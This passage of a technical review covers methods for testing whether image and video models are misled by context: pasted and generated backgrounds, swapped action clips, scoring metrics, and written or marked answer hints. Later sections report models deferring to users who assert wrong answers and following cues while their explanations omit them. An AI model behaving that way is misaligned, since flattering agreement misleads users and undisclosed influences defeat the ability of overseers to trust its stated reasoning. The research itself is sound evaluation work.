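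The right class was among the model's top five in 98.7% of these near misses. In the last layer, the patches moved further towards the right class while the summary vector moved away from it. The researchers wrote a rule that switches to the runner-up answer when the model's confidence is low and the patches supporting the runner-up sit close together. The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost images, made 456 correct answers wrong and, with some other lucky corrections, raised accuracy by 5.7 points. They had tuned it on the same images, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller.

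This does not explain most of the harm from distant backgrounds, because the errors that increased with distance were mainly those in which few patches favoured the object.

### Rendering and repainting

Rendering a scene in 3D software avoids cut edges, because the program calculates light, shadow and scale for the whole picture at once. Philipp Bomatter and colleagues published an out-of-context dataset of this kind in 2021 and tested both people and models on it. Rendering needs a 3D model of every object, and the result may look unlike anything in a model's training data. Experimenters must also choose between realistic lighting and keeping the object's pixels the same in every scene, because an object should look darker in a dim cellar than on a beach.

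Generative models can produce a believable edit of a real photograph much faster. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) kept the scene and replaced the object. In one office photograph, a large piece of ham replaces a laptop. They chose replacements with low, medium or high relatedness to the scene, and used human ratings of real-world size to avoid replacing an object like a laptop with something huge.

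Replacing the object changes the target, as do texture-shape conflict images, which give a cat the skin of an elephant. Replacing it also changes the correct answer, and ham may be harder to name than a laptop. So Merlo and colleagues added a control in which the generator drew a new object of the same category, such as a different laptop. Models scored slightly higher on these pictures than on the originals, perhaps because the generated objects were more typical or because the editing left traces that made them stand out. Either way, the edit affected the score even though the new object fitted the scene as well as the old one.

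Accuracy was about 80% for the original object and for its same-category replacement, about 50% for other objects that suited the scene, and about 40% for objects that suited it less. About 30 of the 40 points were lost while the object still suited the scene. Only the last 10 points or so can be attributed to the scene, and even those come from comparing different objects.

In a second experiment on the same pictures, Merlo and colleagues left the target object unchanged and covered everything else with visual noise. For the objects that suited the scene least, accuracy rose steadily as the noise got heavier, which is good evidence that the scene had been lowering accuracy.

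### Sorting photographs and changing the question

A tester can avoid editing by finding photographs that already differ in the cue. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates this search. For a target such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 lists things that often appear near one, such as a road. An object detector then scores each hydrant photograph for the presence of a road. The researchers take the 50 or 100 photographs with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest, and ask a VLM in three different wordings whether it sees a fire hydrant. They repeat this on photographs without hydrants to see whether a road makes the model report one.

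On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, GPT-4o Mini recognised the target 88.0% of the time with the cue and 67.6% without it. The newer Qwen3.5-9B recognised it 96.9% of the time with the cue and 86.4% without it. When the target was absent, Qwen3.5-9B reported it in 6.8% of photographs with the cue and 0.3% of those without.

The way the cues were chosen inflates these gaps. Hosseini and colleagues began with 32 candidate cues per class, filtered them, and kept the one with the largest gap, so the published averages are averages of maxima. Even useless cues would show a positive gap after such selection. The researchers compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that the signal is real, but that comparison doesn't correct the size of the gaps. A tester could fix this by choosing the cue on half the photographs and measuring the gap on the other half. Also, as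 with the cows on beaches, the photographs without the cue show different objects from those with it. The method is best for finding cues that are worth a controlled test.

The opposite approach is to keep the photograph and change the object in the question. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) started with 50 yes-or-no questions about objects that suited the scene, such as whether a picture of a baseball field contains a bat. Where the answer was yes, it switched to an object that was also present but less expected, such as a vehicle in the baseball picture. Where the answer was no, it switched to an absent object that the scene made more plausible, such as a sheep in a field with a cow. Four VLMs, including GPT-5, got 96% to 100% of the original questions right, but only about 56% to 60% of the new ones, when guessing gives 50%.

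Li and colleagues argue that visual difficulty can't explain the fall because the images are identical, but the objects differ, and the vehicle may be smaller or blurrier than the bat. Their full benchmark adds to this problem because, for its "yes" questions, it only considers objects that cover less of the picture than the median object. They partly address this by splitting the results by size. Among large objects, GPT-5 found 94.3% on an older benchmark of context-consistent questions and 84.3% on theirs, so size doesn't fully explain the fall.

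On the full set of 2,000 questions, GPT-5 got about 79% right and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B about 80%. GPT-5 missed 29% of the objects that were there and reported 11% of those that weren't. ORIC takes little work and leaves no editing marks, but it is not strictly a cue-injection test because the target changes.

### Photographing the target twice

A tester who has access to the real scene can avoid most of these problems by taking two photographs. Merlo and colleagues checked their results on such a set, VISIONS, which contains 1,136 photographs of indoor scenes where people had physically placed an object that either suited the room or didn't. One model they examined closely showed much the same patterns on these photographs as on the generated pictures, so the generator is less likely to have caused them.

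*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe. Researchers photographed 130 skin lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas), each with and without violet surgical ink on the skin, and gave the network both sets of pictures. A mark like this, or a written word, can be added without altering the target.

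The network correctly classified 84.1% of the benign moles without ink but only 45.8% with ink, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. It detected 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it, because ink is an aligned cue for a melanoma. The researchers suspect that many of the melanomas in the training images had ink beside them. Testing the network only on inked melanomas would not have revealed the increase in false alarms.

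They also cropped the inked pictures to leave just the lesion. False alarms fell to 3, below the 17 seen without ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. Perhaps it made the lesion larger in the frame or removed other distractions. Cropping may be a good remedy, but it does not isolate the effect of the ink.

### Faults to look for

Visible edges are the most obvious fault of a pasted image. They don't bias a comparison between two sets of pasted images as long as the edges are equally bad in both, which a tester can check by measuring them. On a separate sample of 30,000 images, Bersch and colleagues measured the jump in brightness and colour across each object's outline and added it to their statistical model. The estimated decline with distance barely changed, from 0.585 to 0.583 points per 100 ranks.

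Generative edits rarely have hard edges, but the generator can leave its own artifacts in the picture or alter things outside the area being edited. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removed objects with one generator, then remade all the edited images with another of a quite different type. The gap it had found between people and models remained. Repeating the edits this way is a strong check and takes fairly little work.

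Scale and lighting are harder to get right. In ImageNet-OOC1k, most pasted objects take up about half the width or height of the scene, so a beetle can be as big as a bus. The researchers drew size and position at random, regardless of distance, which keeps this problem from favouring one end of the distance range, but individual pictures can still look wrong. They checked 18 properties, such as size, position and outline, and none correlated with distance above 0.027. After they adjusted for some scenes and cutouts being harder than others, the average decline shrank from 14.5 points to 9.9, so about a third of the raw effect was due to which cutouts ended up at which distance. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate a mismatch in meaning from a mismatch in appearance, such as an object lit for a studio standing in a forest.

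Traces of a removed object, such as its shadow, can spoil a background-only version. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), which removes objects from driving scenes, notes that effects outside an object's outline can still imply that it is there. The researchers compared three removal tools on a sample of 100 outputs before choosing one, and reviewed the outlines by hand. Filling the hole can also bring the object back. Xiao and colleagues avoided generative filling because a model might have learned that an insect is the natural thing to put on a flower.

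The shape of the removed area can also give clues about the object. A network that Xiao and colleagues trained on objects against black backgrounds still got about 23% right on background-only images, apparently because the size of the covered box hints at the size of the object. The silhouettes in No-FG give more clues, as the 26.7% in the table shows. Testing a model that was never trained on useful backgrounds is a good way to find such clues. In unedited photographs, the object itself may still be present. Hosseini and colleagues had to drop keyboards, dining tables and sports balls from their COCO results on false reports because many photographs contained them without a label, so a model that reported one could be right.

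A blank background may not be neutral, because a model's training images may never have included an object floating on black. Bersch and colleagues tried black, white and random noise. Accuracy differed little between the three, so the colour doesn't matter much, but it was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. The similar results don't show that a blank is neutral, since all three backgrounds are equally strange. Blurring the scenery doesn't solve the problem, because Xiao and colleagues found that blurred backgrounds still helped. A photograph of an unrevealing place, the fairer baseline for MIME, would help here too. If the questions are yes-or-no, the tester should also run them on an empty image, because Hosseini and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL answered yes to about 6% of questions about objects in a completely black picture.

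Finally, a new background can make a second answer correct. ImageNet has classes called "seashore" and "valley", and when Bersch and colleagues showed models the empty scenes, some answers correctly named the scene. A model that says "seashore" for a toaster on a beach has therefore not made a perceptual mistake. The tester should show the model the background alone and, if it correctly names the scene, either reword the question to ask about the object or remove the item.

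People also have to check the images, and they will reject many of them. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) generated images that contradict what models expect, and kept 88.9% of those with an altered colour, 50.6% of those with an altered direction and 36.4% of those with an altered count. Some rejected images were ambiguous or badly drawn, and the generator also seemed to revert to the familiar version. If reviewers reject more mismatched images than aligned ones, the two sets will no longer contain the same targets, so an item should stay in the test only if all of its versions pass.

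## Making the altered videos

A photograph shows the whole target at once, but in a video of an action the target is a movement that unfolds over many frames, while most of the background stays the same. A model given eight frames from a ten-second clip therefore receives most of the background in every frame but only fragments of the movement.

A single frame may also reveal the action even without the scenery. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, note that a network can learn to recognize swimming from a swimsuit or guitar playing from a guitar, even though people can swim without a swimsuit or hold a guitar without playing it. They also cite a network that reached 83.0% accuracy on UCF-101 after training on only three frames per video. Testers who work with video therefore have to separate the scenery from the still appearance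 of people and objects, and both from the movement.

### Cutting people out of clips

The 2022 Human-centric Analysis Toolkit (HAT) makes altered copies of existing clips without manual labelling. In *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*, Chung, Wu and Russakovsky used it on Kinetics-400, a standard collection of clips showing 400 kinds of action.

One program outlines the person in every frame. A second program removes the person and fills the hole with plausible scenery, a step known as inpainting. HAT then produces three kinds of clip:

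- Person-only clips show the person on a flat colour. The colour is the average of the whole dataset, because the average of a single clip could reveal a green sports field or blue water.
- Background-only clips show the scenery with the person gone.
- Swapped clips show the person on the background-only version of a different clip.

Earlier researchers often filled the hole with grey, which in a video leaves a moving outline that may show the entire action. Inpainting reduces the problem, though a poor fill can still leave a moving smudge. The public code from Chung, Wu and Russakovsky uses a different inpainting program, E2FGVI, from the one in the paper, so clips made with it may not reproduce the published scores exactly.

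HAT has four sets of swapped clips, which differ in where the background comes from. To find which actions have similar backgrounds, HAT runs a place-recognition network on all the clips and averages the results for each action. A "close" background comes from one of the five most similar actions, and a "far" background comes from one of the 200 least similar. The table shows the percentage of clips for which CSN, the most accurate of the 74 networks tested on the original clips, named each action.

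| Clip | Person's action | Background's action |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.4 | (same action) |
| Background only | (no person) | 59.0 |
| Swapped, same action | 72.9 | (same action) |
| Swapped, close action | 35.6 | 28.4 |
| Swapped, random action | 25.2 | 32.2 |
| Swapped, far action | 22.1 | 38.0 |

Like Mixed-Same for photographs, the same-action swap measures the effect of cutting and pasting alone, which lowers accuracy by about 10 points. Taking the background from a random other action lowers it by another 48. The 10-point figure is approximate because HAT makes swapped clips only when the person fills between 5% and 50% of every frame, which leaves 5,631 of the 19,877 originals.

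Background-only accuracy was around 70% of original accuracy for all the networks, while person-only accuracy was around 20%. Chung and colleagues conclude that about 70% of the accuracy comes from outside the person, but the background-only clips show only that the background is often enough to get the answer. A network might still use the person when one is visible. The swapped clips are better evidence because they contain both a person and a background.

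HAT's biggest weakness is that it treats anything a person is holding as background. When it moves someone drinking coffee to a new scene, it leaves out the mug. Without such objects, some actions may be impossible to recognise. The mug may also remain in the background-only clip, where it is a much stronger clue to the action than the kitchen is. Testers who use HAT should have people label the swapped clips and drop any clip whose action those people can't identify.

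### Two ways to count background errors

HAT has two scores for swapped clips. Suppose that a person performing action A appears on the background of action B. Then

Swap Human Accuracy (SHAcc) = clips labelled A ÷ all swapped clips,

Swap Background Error (SBErr) = clips labelled B ÷ all swapped clips.

SHAcc measures accuracy, as the share of answers that name the person's action. SBErr measures cue following, as the share that name the background's action. On random swaps, the 74 networks averaged 16.8% SHAcc and 29.5% SBErr, so more than half of their answers named neither action.

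Later papers use different denominators for SBErr. Zhou and colleagues divide by all clips, but Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025), in *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, describe SBErr as a percentage of the wrong predictions. The original paper supports dividing by all clips. In it, Chung and colleagues write that a network with an SHAcc of about 18% falsely assigns 34% "of the validation videos" to the background's class.

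Dividing the original score by (1 − SHAcc) converts it into a share of errors. This changes the score little when accuracy is low, but the results from Zhou and colleagues show how large the change can be. They gave each model five options for each swapped clip: the person's action, the background's action and three random ones. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, and all numbers are percentages.

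| Model | Person's action | Background's action | Other | Background's share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | 45.7 | 48.4 | 5.9 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 40.3 | 48.8 | 10.9 | 81.8 |
| SlowOnly (action classifier) | 35.8 | 55.4 | 8.8 | 86.3 |
| CLIP | 29.3 | 53.7 | 17.1 | 75.8 |
| SigLIP2 (similar to CLIP) | 25.5 | 58.9 | 15.6 | 79.0 |

InternVL3-78B ranks best of the five models when the tester divides the number of errors caused by the background by the number of clips, but worst when the tester divides it by the total number of errors. The model makes fewer other errors than the rest, so the background accounts for nearly all of its mistakes. Both calculations are legitimate, but their scores are not comparable.

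The choice also affects how well a fix seems to work. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a network to keep information about movement separate from information about still appearance. On one set of clips, SHAcc rose from 9.6% to 16.1% and SBErr fell from 36.3% to 33.7%. If SBErr is a share of errors, as they describe it, the network chose the background's action in 32.8% of all clips before the change and 28.3% after. The fall is then 4.5 points instead of 2.6, so the method worked better than it appears to from the published figures.

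### What pulls a model towards the background

In 94% of the swapped clips, InternVL3-78B chose either the label for the person's action or the label for the scenery, and it split almost evenly between them. It can evidently connect both the person and the scenery with the right labels, but it can't reliably tell which of them the question is about, even though the question asks what action "is being performed", which can only refer to the person.

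When Zhou and colleagues gave InternVL3 more frames from each clip, it chose the person's action more often and the background's less often. A larger model also chose the person's action more often, but it did not choose the background's less often. Chung and colleagues had found a similar trend in older networks, where those trained on eight, five and three frames per clip kept 67.9%, 68.3% and 69.4% of their accuracy, respectively, when the person was gone. That trend is weak because the differences are small and the researchers compared existing networks without retraining them. The InternVL3 result is stronger because only the number of frames changed.

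The number of frames also makes it hard to compare types of model. Zhou and colleagues conclude that video models rely on the background less than CLIP and SigLIP2 do, but those two received only the middle frame of each clip, which shows no motion. The difference may come more from the input than from the model.

How often CLIP was misled also depended on which action the background came from. Besides weather forecasts, the backgrounds that often misled it included decorating a Christmas tree (75%), cutting pineapple (70%) and cleaning a toilet (68%). The rate was zero for dancing ballet, washing feet and playing the clarinet. Zhou and colleagues attribute these differences to how distinctive the scenes are. But the Christmas tree, pineapple and toilet are also the objects of the actions, and HAT leaves objects in the background, so some of the apparent effect of scenery is probably due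 to objects.

Wording has a moderate effect. With a plain question, GPT-4o Mini chose the person's action in 39.1% of clips and the action suggested by the background in 51.4%. Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 20 prompts, showing it the scores after each attempt. The best prompt, which began "Ignore where the video takes place", changed the figures to 46.7% and 41.6%. These figures somewhat overstate the method's effect because they come from the best of the 20 prompts. On average, the prompts lowered background errors by about 6 points.

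The prompts fell into two groups of ten, one with background errors of 42% to 44% and the other with 46% to 50%. Every prompt in the better group used the word "ignore", "ignoring" or "disregard", but so did two in the worse group. Phrases such as "without using any clues from the background" were mostly less effective. These differences are large for sentences that mean the same thing, so a tester should choose more than one wording in advance and try each.

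SBErr needs SHAcc beside it because a model can make fewer background errors without choosing the person's action more often. One of the hand-written prompts put "a video of a human" before each option. With this prompt, GPT-4o Mini's background errors fell from 51.4% to 46.7%, but its choices of the person's action also fell, from 39.1% to 33.9%, because it chose the random options more often.

### Repairs as a check on the scores

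Zhou and colleagues also tried to repair SlowOnly, using 50 of the Kinetics actions and training every version from scratch. Their results help check HAT, because a network with no access to the background should get a predictable score.

| Training | Ordinary clips | SHAcc | SBErr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 49.9 | 9.6 | 23.4 |
| Person only | 23.5 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| Both inputs, learned weighting | 52.0 | 12.8 | 19.6 |
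| Ordinary and swapped clips | 46.6 | 14.7 | 14.4 |
| Learned weighting and swapped clips | 23.9 | 22.5 | 1.9 |

The person-only network from the opening section, which saw only cut-out people, has almost the same accuracy on ordinary and swapped clips. Its background errors are close to the 2% that random guessing among 50 actions would give. Both results are as expected, but its SHAcc of 23.3% shows that removing a bad clue does not teach it much about movement. Some of the 26 points it loses on ordinary clips must come from missing objects such as mugs and bats, which are removed along with the scenery.

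Giving the network both the full clip and the cut-out person raised ordinary accuracy by 2 points and lowered background errors by 4, but the network still predicted the background's action more often than the person's.

To make the swapped training clips, Zhou and colleagues pasted each person onto an unrelated photograph of a place, which doubled the number of clips. Background errors fell by 9 points, but ordinary accuracy also fell by 3. Part of the improvement may come from practice with pasted people, since the test clips contain them too. But accuracy on real footage of mimes also rose, from 6.9% to 10.2%, so that practice can't explain all of the improvement.

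The bottom row combines two repairs. The network learns how much weight to give the person and the background, and its training includes swapped clips. Adding those clips made its scores nearly identical to those of the person-only network, which suggests that it learned to give the background almost no weight. This combination halves accuracy on ordinary clips, but a tester who looked only at SBErr, which fell from 23.4% to 1.9%, would call it the best repair.

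### Clues on the person

HAT cannot show whether a model recognises a movement or just the clothes and posture of the person making it. Li and colleagues built two sets of clips to separate these. SCUBA clips keep the moving person but replace the background with a still picture, which may be a photograph of a place, a computer-generated painting or a pattern of wavy stripes. Each SCUFO clip repeats a single frame from a SCUBA clip, so nothing moves. A network that still names the action in a SCUFO clip must be relying on something visible in a single frame. Since the background is unrelated to the action, the network must be using the person or whatever came with them.

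To check that the clips were still recognisable, the researchers asked online workers whether the moving part showed the labelled action. At least two of three workers said yes for 85% of the Kinetics clips and 96% of the UCF-101 clips. The workers had an easier task than the networks, because they only had to confirm a label. To check that the old scenery was gone, the researchers tested a classifier that used only place features. Its accuracy on the new clips was at most a fifth of its accuracy on the originals.

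These results are percentages for a Video Swin Transformer, a standard video network, on Kinetics-400. FAME and StillMix are training methods meant to reduce reliance on still cues. "SCUBA only" is the share of clips the network got right when the person moved but wrong when the same person was frozen.

| Training | Ordinary | SCUBA | SCUFO | SCUBA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0 | 41.7 | 18.2 | 25.9 |
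| FAME | 73.8 | 48.8 | 21.3 | 30.0 |
| StillMix | 73.9 | 44.1 | 5.5 | 39.4 |

With standard training, the network recognised 18% of the actions from a frozen person on an unrelated background. FAME, which cuts out the moving region and gives it a new background, raised the score on moving people (SCUBA) by 7 points, but it also raised the score on frozen people (SCUFO) by 3. Some of the gain on moving people therefore seems to come from relying more on their appearance.

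StillMix trains a helper network on single frames, finds the frames from which that network predicts an action with high confidence, and blends them into unrelated training clips without changing the clips' labels. This discourages the main network from relying on anything that doesn't move. The method added about 8% to the training time and barely reduced ordinary accuracy.

Most of StillMix's 13-point gain in the last column comes from failing on frozen clips, since the SCUBA score rose by only 2.4 points while the SCUFO score fell by 12.7. StillMix aims for this, but getting worse at stills does not make a network better at recognising movement. Recognising archery from one frame of someone drawing a bow is also not always a fault. On ARAS, a set of real clips of actions in unusual places, StillMix raised accuracy from 60.2% to 62.5%, which is probably a fairer measure of its benefit.

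A still background also causes a problem if the original camera was panning, because the person then slides across a fixed picture. HAT puts moving backgrounds behind people, but the motion in those backgrounds comes from a different camera. Using clips filmed with a fixed camera avoids both problems.

### Real footage of unusual scenes

Mimetics, which Philippe Weinzaepfel and Grégory Rogez published in 2021, avoids editing by using 713 real clips of people miming 50 of the Kinetics actions without the usual objects or places. The clips have no cut edges and no animated figures like those in MIME, but the dataset doesn't include a second version of each mime in a fitting place. Mimetics can therefore show that a model does badly without its usual context, but not how much a given background helps or harms it.

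Zhou and colleagues report that SlowOnly got 6.3% of the mimes right and CLIP 5.8% when choosing among all 400 Kinetics labels. With five options, InternVL3-78B got 66.6%. That is 21 points above its score on swapped clips, but the mimes are an easier test because they have no background action to put among the options. Mimetics may be most useful as a check on synthetic clips. Chung and colleagues found that networks with a high SHAcc also tended to do well on Mimetics, so HAT's pasted clips seem to rank networks much as real clips do.

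Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) built UNSCENE, another collection of real footage, for *MASH-VLM*. They gathered 719 YouTube clips of actions in unusual places, such as boxing in a library, and 601 clips of places with nobody in them, such as a snowy mountain. The empty places serve as background-only videos without inpainting, so they contain no traces of a removed person. To write the questions, the researchers gave GPT-4 the name of each scene and asked which actions would be likely there. A model gets credit only if it answers yes to a true label and no to one of these likely but false labels, so random guessing would score 25%.

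| | Empty scene: action | Unusual scene: action | Unusual scene: place |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat2 | 30.8 | 42.0 | 51.0 |
| ST-LLM | 24.8 | 44.4 | 36.3 |
| MASH-VLM | 54.9 | 38.4 | 80.3 |

MASH-VLM is the researchers' own model. It stops the parts of its input that describe appearance from mixing directly with those that describe change over time, and it places both at an equal distance from the question. It averages 57.9%, compared with 41.3% for VideoChat2, but the gain comes from empty scenes and from naming the place. It does slightly worse than both older models at recognising an action in an unusual place, the task closest to a cue-injection test. All three models are small, and newer ones have long since overtaken them.

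### Likely actions and expected endings

In *MoHallBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the videos' original backgrounds and changed the questions instead. They counted how often each action occurs in each kind of room in Charades, a collection of household videos, then asked models about actions that were likely in the room but absent from the clip, such as cooking in a kitchen. They asked every question in two forms, whether the video shows the action and whether it shows nobody doing it, so that a model couldn't do well by always saying yes.

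In video, earlier events also provide context. Chen and colleagues cut clips of 11 sports just before the ending, so that, for example, a diver leaves the board but never reaches the water. They then asked whether the ending was there. A third test pairs two similar-looking segments of the same source video, only one of which contains the action. The table gives the strictest score, in per cent, which requires correct answers to both forms of the question.

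| | Likely in the room | Missing ending | Lookalike clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-LM-8B | 63.1 | 22.3 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.6 | 11.5 | 36.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 50.1 | 5.5 | 27.9 |
| Molmo-2-8B | 49.9 | 11.1 | 24.4 |
| Tarsier2-7B | 48.5 | 29.1 | 31.7 |

Models make the most errors when a video's ending is missing. InternVL3-8B was right about 99.8% of the endings that were present but only 5.6% of those that were missing. Its answers to the two forms of the question agreed 94.5% of the time, so the errors are not just a habit of saying yes. Qwen3-VL-8B was tested on diving clips that stopped before the diver entered the water. When it saw the first 10% of the dive, it correctly said 80% of the time that the diver had not entered the water. When it saw the first 70%, it was right 0.5% of the time. By that point, the earlier movement was a stronger misleading cue than any background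 in these tests.

The evidence about rooms is less clear. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly rejected 66% of absent actions when they were rare for the room and 49% when they were common. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the room misleads the model. But when they divided the common actions by how specific each was to the room, the model rejected 67% of the actions specific to that room and only 42% of those common everywhere, such as picking something up. If the room caused most of the errors, the room's own actions should have been harder to reject. Perhaps the model expects everyday actions in any room, or perhaps some of them occur in the clips without being labeled.

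### Keeping the background and changing the action

The lookalike clips reverse the usual design by keeping the background fixed and changing the target. *No Place to Hide* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this on a larger scale with VidPair-Halluc, a set of 1,000 pairs of generated videos. A language model writes a story with a blank for the detail that differs, such as whether a woman chooses or folds a dress. An image generator draws the opening pictures, and a video generator continues each scene from the last frame of the previous one. Reviewers removed pairs in which the background drifted or the difference was unclear.

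Pairs of videos with matching scenes scored 0.94 for visual similarity, while random pairs scored 0.21. The researchers measured this on the opening frame of each scene, so the backgrounds could still diverge later.

On yes-or-no questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.2%, GPT-5-mini 29.3% and people 74.3%. On multiple-choice questions, where the score penalises both missed and false choices, they scored 67.3%, 64.8% and 89.2% respectively. Since people missed about a quarter of the yes-or-no questions, some of them are probably unclear, and a fair target for a model is well below 100%. Both this benchmark and MoHallBench appeared in mid-2026, but neither tested that year's leading models, which may do considerably better.

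A model that gives the same answer for both videos in a pair has missed the difference between them. It may have relied on the shared background, or it may not have seen the hands clearly enough to tell choosing from folding. VidPair-Halluc can't distinguish these two causes, because the background never changes. To tell them apart, a tester would also need to put the same two actions on a neutral background.

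Some of the pairs consist of a video and the same video played backwards. Both contain the same frames, so only the order of events distinguishes them, not the scenery or the person's appearance. This method requires no outlines or inpainting. It suits actions that mean something different in reverse, such as opening a door, which becomes closing it. It doesn't work for waving, which looks much the same in both directions. Some reversed clips, such as one of someone pouring water, also show something that never happens in real life.

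## Adding words or marks that name an answer

An endorsement is a cue that names an answer outright. A tester can add "the answer is B" to the question or put a mark in the picture that points to option B. A background only suggests an answer, as a basketball court suggests a basketball shot.

Endorsements let a tester choose exactly which option the cue suggests. The same sentence can endorse the right answer in one version of an item and a wrong answer in another, so the two versions differ by a single letter. The tester doesn't need to cut out an object or find scenery. Because the endorsed answer is always among the options, the tester can also measure how often a model follows the cue, which MIME's multiple-choice format does not allow.

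The drawback is that a model may follow an endorsement out of deference to the user, which has nothing to do with scenery. Researchers call this deference sycophancy. In an example from *PENDULUM* (2025), two models correctly count three soccer players in a picture, then agree with a user who says there are two.

*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence of deference. The team took maths problems shown entirely in an image, kept the ones a model usually solved, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. Models chose that answer more often when the sentence attributed it to a Stanford professor than when the user said they thought it was right. The user's version was also more tentative and ended by asking what the model thought, so authority may not explain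 the whole difference. For most wordings, moving the sentence from the prompt into the image had little effect.

Reliance on written claims and reliance on scenery also seem to be separate weaknesses. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measured both in 18 VLMs. For text, they measured the error rate when a sentence pasted into the picture denied that a visible object was there, then subtracted the error rate when the pasted sentence agreed with the picture, to remove the effect of having writing on the image. For scenery, they erased an object, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked whether the erased object was there. They subtracted the error rate for an unrelated object that was also absent from the error rate for the erased one.

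The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.76 to 0.20. Eighteen models are too few to show whether the true correlation is negative or zero, but a strong positive one is unlikely. A quick test with written hints therefore can't replace a test with misleading backgrounds.

Models can also favour the scene over the writing in it. In *When VLMs Trust Context*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) asked 15 models to read printed words that conflicted with the surrounding scene, which served as the misleading cue. On clear images, the models replaced the word with a more plausible one between 8% and 59% of the time.

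### Polygons with an answer marked

In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested endorsements placed in the image, the text or both. In one set of items, the model sees coloured polygons and has to answer a question such as what colour the eight-sided one is. The polygons, question, options and correct answer stay the same while the endorsements change.

| Version | Mark in the image | Sentence in the text |
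|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | none |
| Image only | right or wrong answer | none |
| Text only | none | right or wrong answer |
| Both, aligned | right answer | right answer |
| Both, misleading | wrong answer | the same wrong answer |
| Conflicting | right (or wrong) answer | wrong (or right) answer |

The conflicting versions are useful because a model can't follow both cues, so its choice shows which one has more influence.

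On 100 polygon scenes, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 50 right without cues, 91 with an aligned mark in the image and 4 with a misleading one. The aligned mark helped by 41 points and the misleading mark hurt by 46, a swing of 87 points. With a mark and a sentence together, the model got 96 right when both were aligned and 2 when both were misleading.

Copying the marked option is enough to explain the gain, so the score of 91 does not show that the marks helped the model see the polygons better. Suppose the model copies the marked option in 87% of scenes without looking at the polygons, and otherwise does as well as it does without cues. It would then score 93.5 with aligned marks and 6.5 with misleading ones, close to the real results. A tester who ran only the aligned version might have reported the marks as a successful visual aid.

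### Whether the explanation mentions the cue

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also had the models reason before answering, and used a language model to check whether each explanation mentioned the cue. A reference to the mark or the suggestion counted even if the explanation rejected the cue, but merely repeating the answer the cue pointed to did not. Two people reviewed a sample of 100 responses, and the automatic labels matched their final labels in 112 of 113 judgments.

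For the main comparison, the researchers used the 50 scenes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly without cues. Each scene appeared once with a misleading mark and once with the same mark plus a misleading sentence.

| Response | Mark only | Mark and sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the cue and mentioned one | 4 | 43 |
| Followed the cue and mentioned none | 40 | 6 |
| Did not follow, but mentioned one | 3 | 0 |
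| Did not follow and mentioned none | 3 | 1 |

Adding the sentence raised the rate at which the model followed the cue from 88% to 98%, while the rate at which it followed the cue without mentioning it fell from 80% to 12%. Someone who read only the explanations might have thought the model had become more reliable, when it was wrong slightly more often.

The fall in unmentioned cue following is far too large to be chance, but the rise in cue following is only five scenes. The researchers chose this comparison after the fact, and the interval for the rise included zero once they corrected for 24 such comparisons. The point doesn't depend on the rise, because it also holds in another version, where the sentence attributed the suggestion to an earlier annotator and warned that it might be incorrect. Over 49 scenes, the model followed the suggestion 43 times, as it had without the warning, but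 unmentioned cue following fell from 39 scenes to 5.

An explanation can also mention one cue and omit another. The model gave 49 wrong answers when both cues were present. Its explanations mentioned only the sentence in 35 cases, only the mark in 3, both in 5 and neither in 6. They left out the mark in 41 cases, although the mark alone had misled the model in 44 of the 50 scenes.

Asking for more disclosure does not reliably help either. When the prompt asked the model to give visual evidence and mention any cues, the number of times it followed a cue without mentioning it fell from 6 to 0 on 40 polygon scenes, but it still chose the endorsed wrong answer 39 times. Across 12 combinations of model and task, this prompt increased cue following in seven, reduced it in three and left it unchanged in two.

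A tester therefore needs to compare the accuracy of the answers, not just read the explanations, to know whether a cue had an effect. The tester can then use the explanations to check whether a reader would have noticed that effect.

A further experiment suggests that the reasoning in an explanation may matter less than the answer it contains. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was shown 50 photographs with misleading cues and answered after reading different parts of its own earlier output. It got 3 right after reading its misled explanation, 30 after its explanation from the clean version, and 38 after its clean answer alone. It adopted that bare answer all 50 times, even when it was wrong. Removing the answer from the clean explanation reduced the score from 30 to 1. The edited explanations contained mostly generic remarks, so detailed visual reasoning might still be useful.

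### How much the models differ

Rahimiakbar and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other open-weight models, and with COCO photographs in which they had recoloured an object. In the table, the percentage before each arrow is the result for the mark alone, and the percentage after it is the result for the mark and sentence together.

| | Scenes | Followed the cue | Followed without mentioning one |
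|---|---|---|---|
| **Polygons** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 88 → 98 | 80 → 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 17 → 50 | 4 → 0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 94 → 100 | 12 → 0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 18 | 83 → 89 | 39 → 61 |
| **Photographs** | | | |
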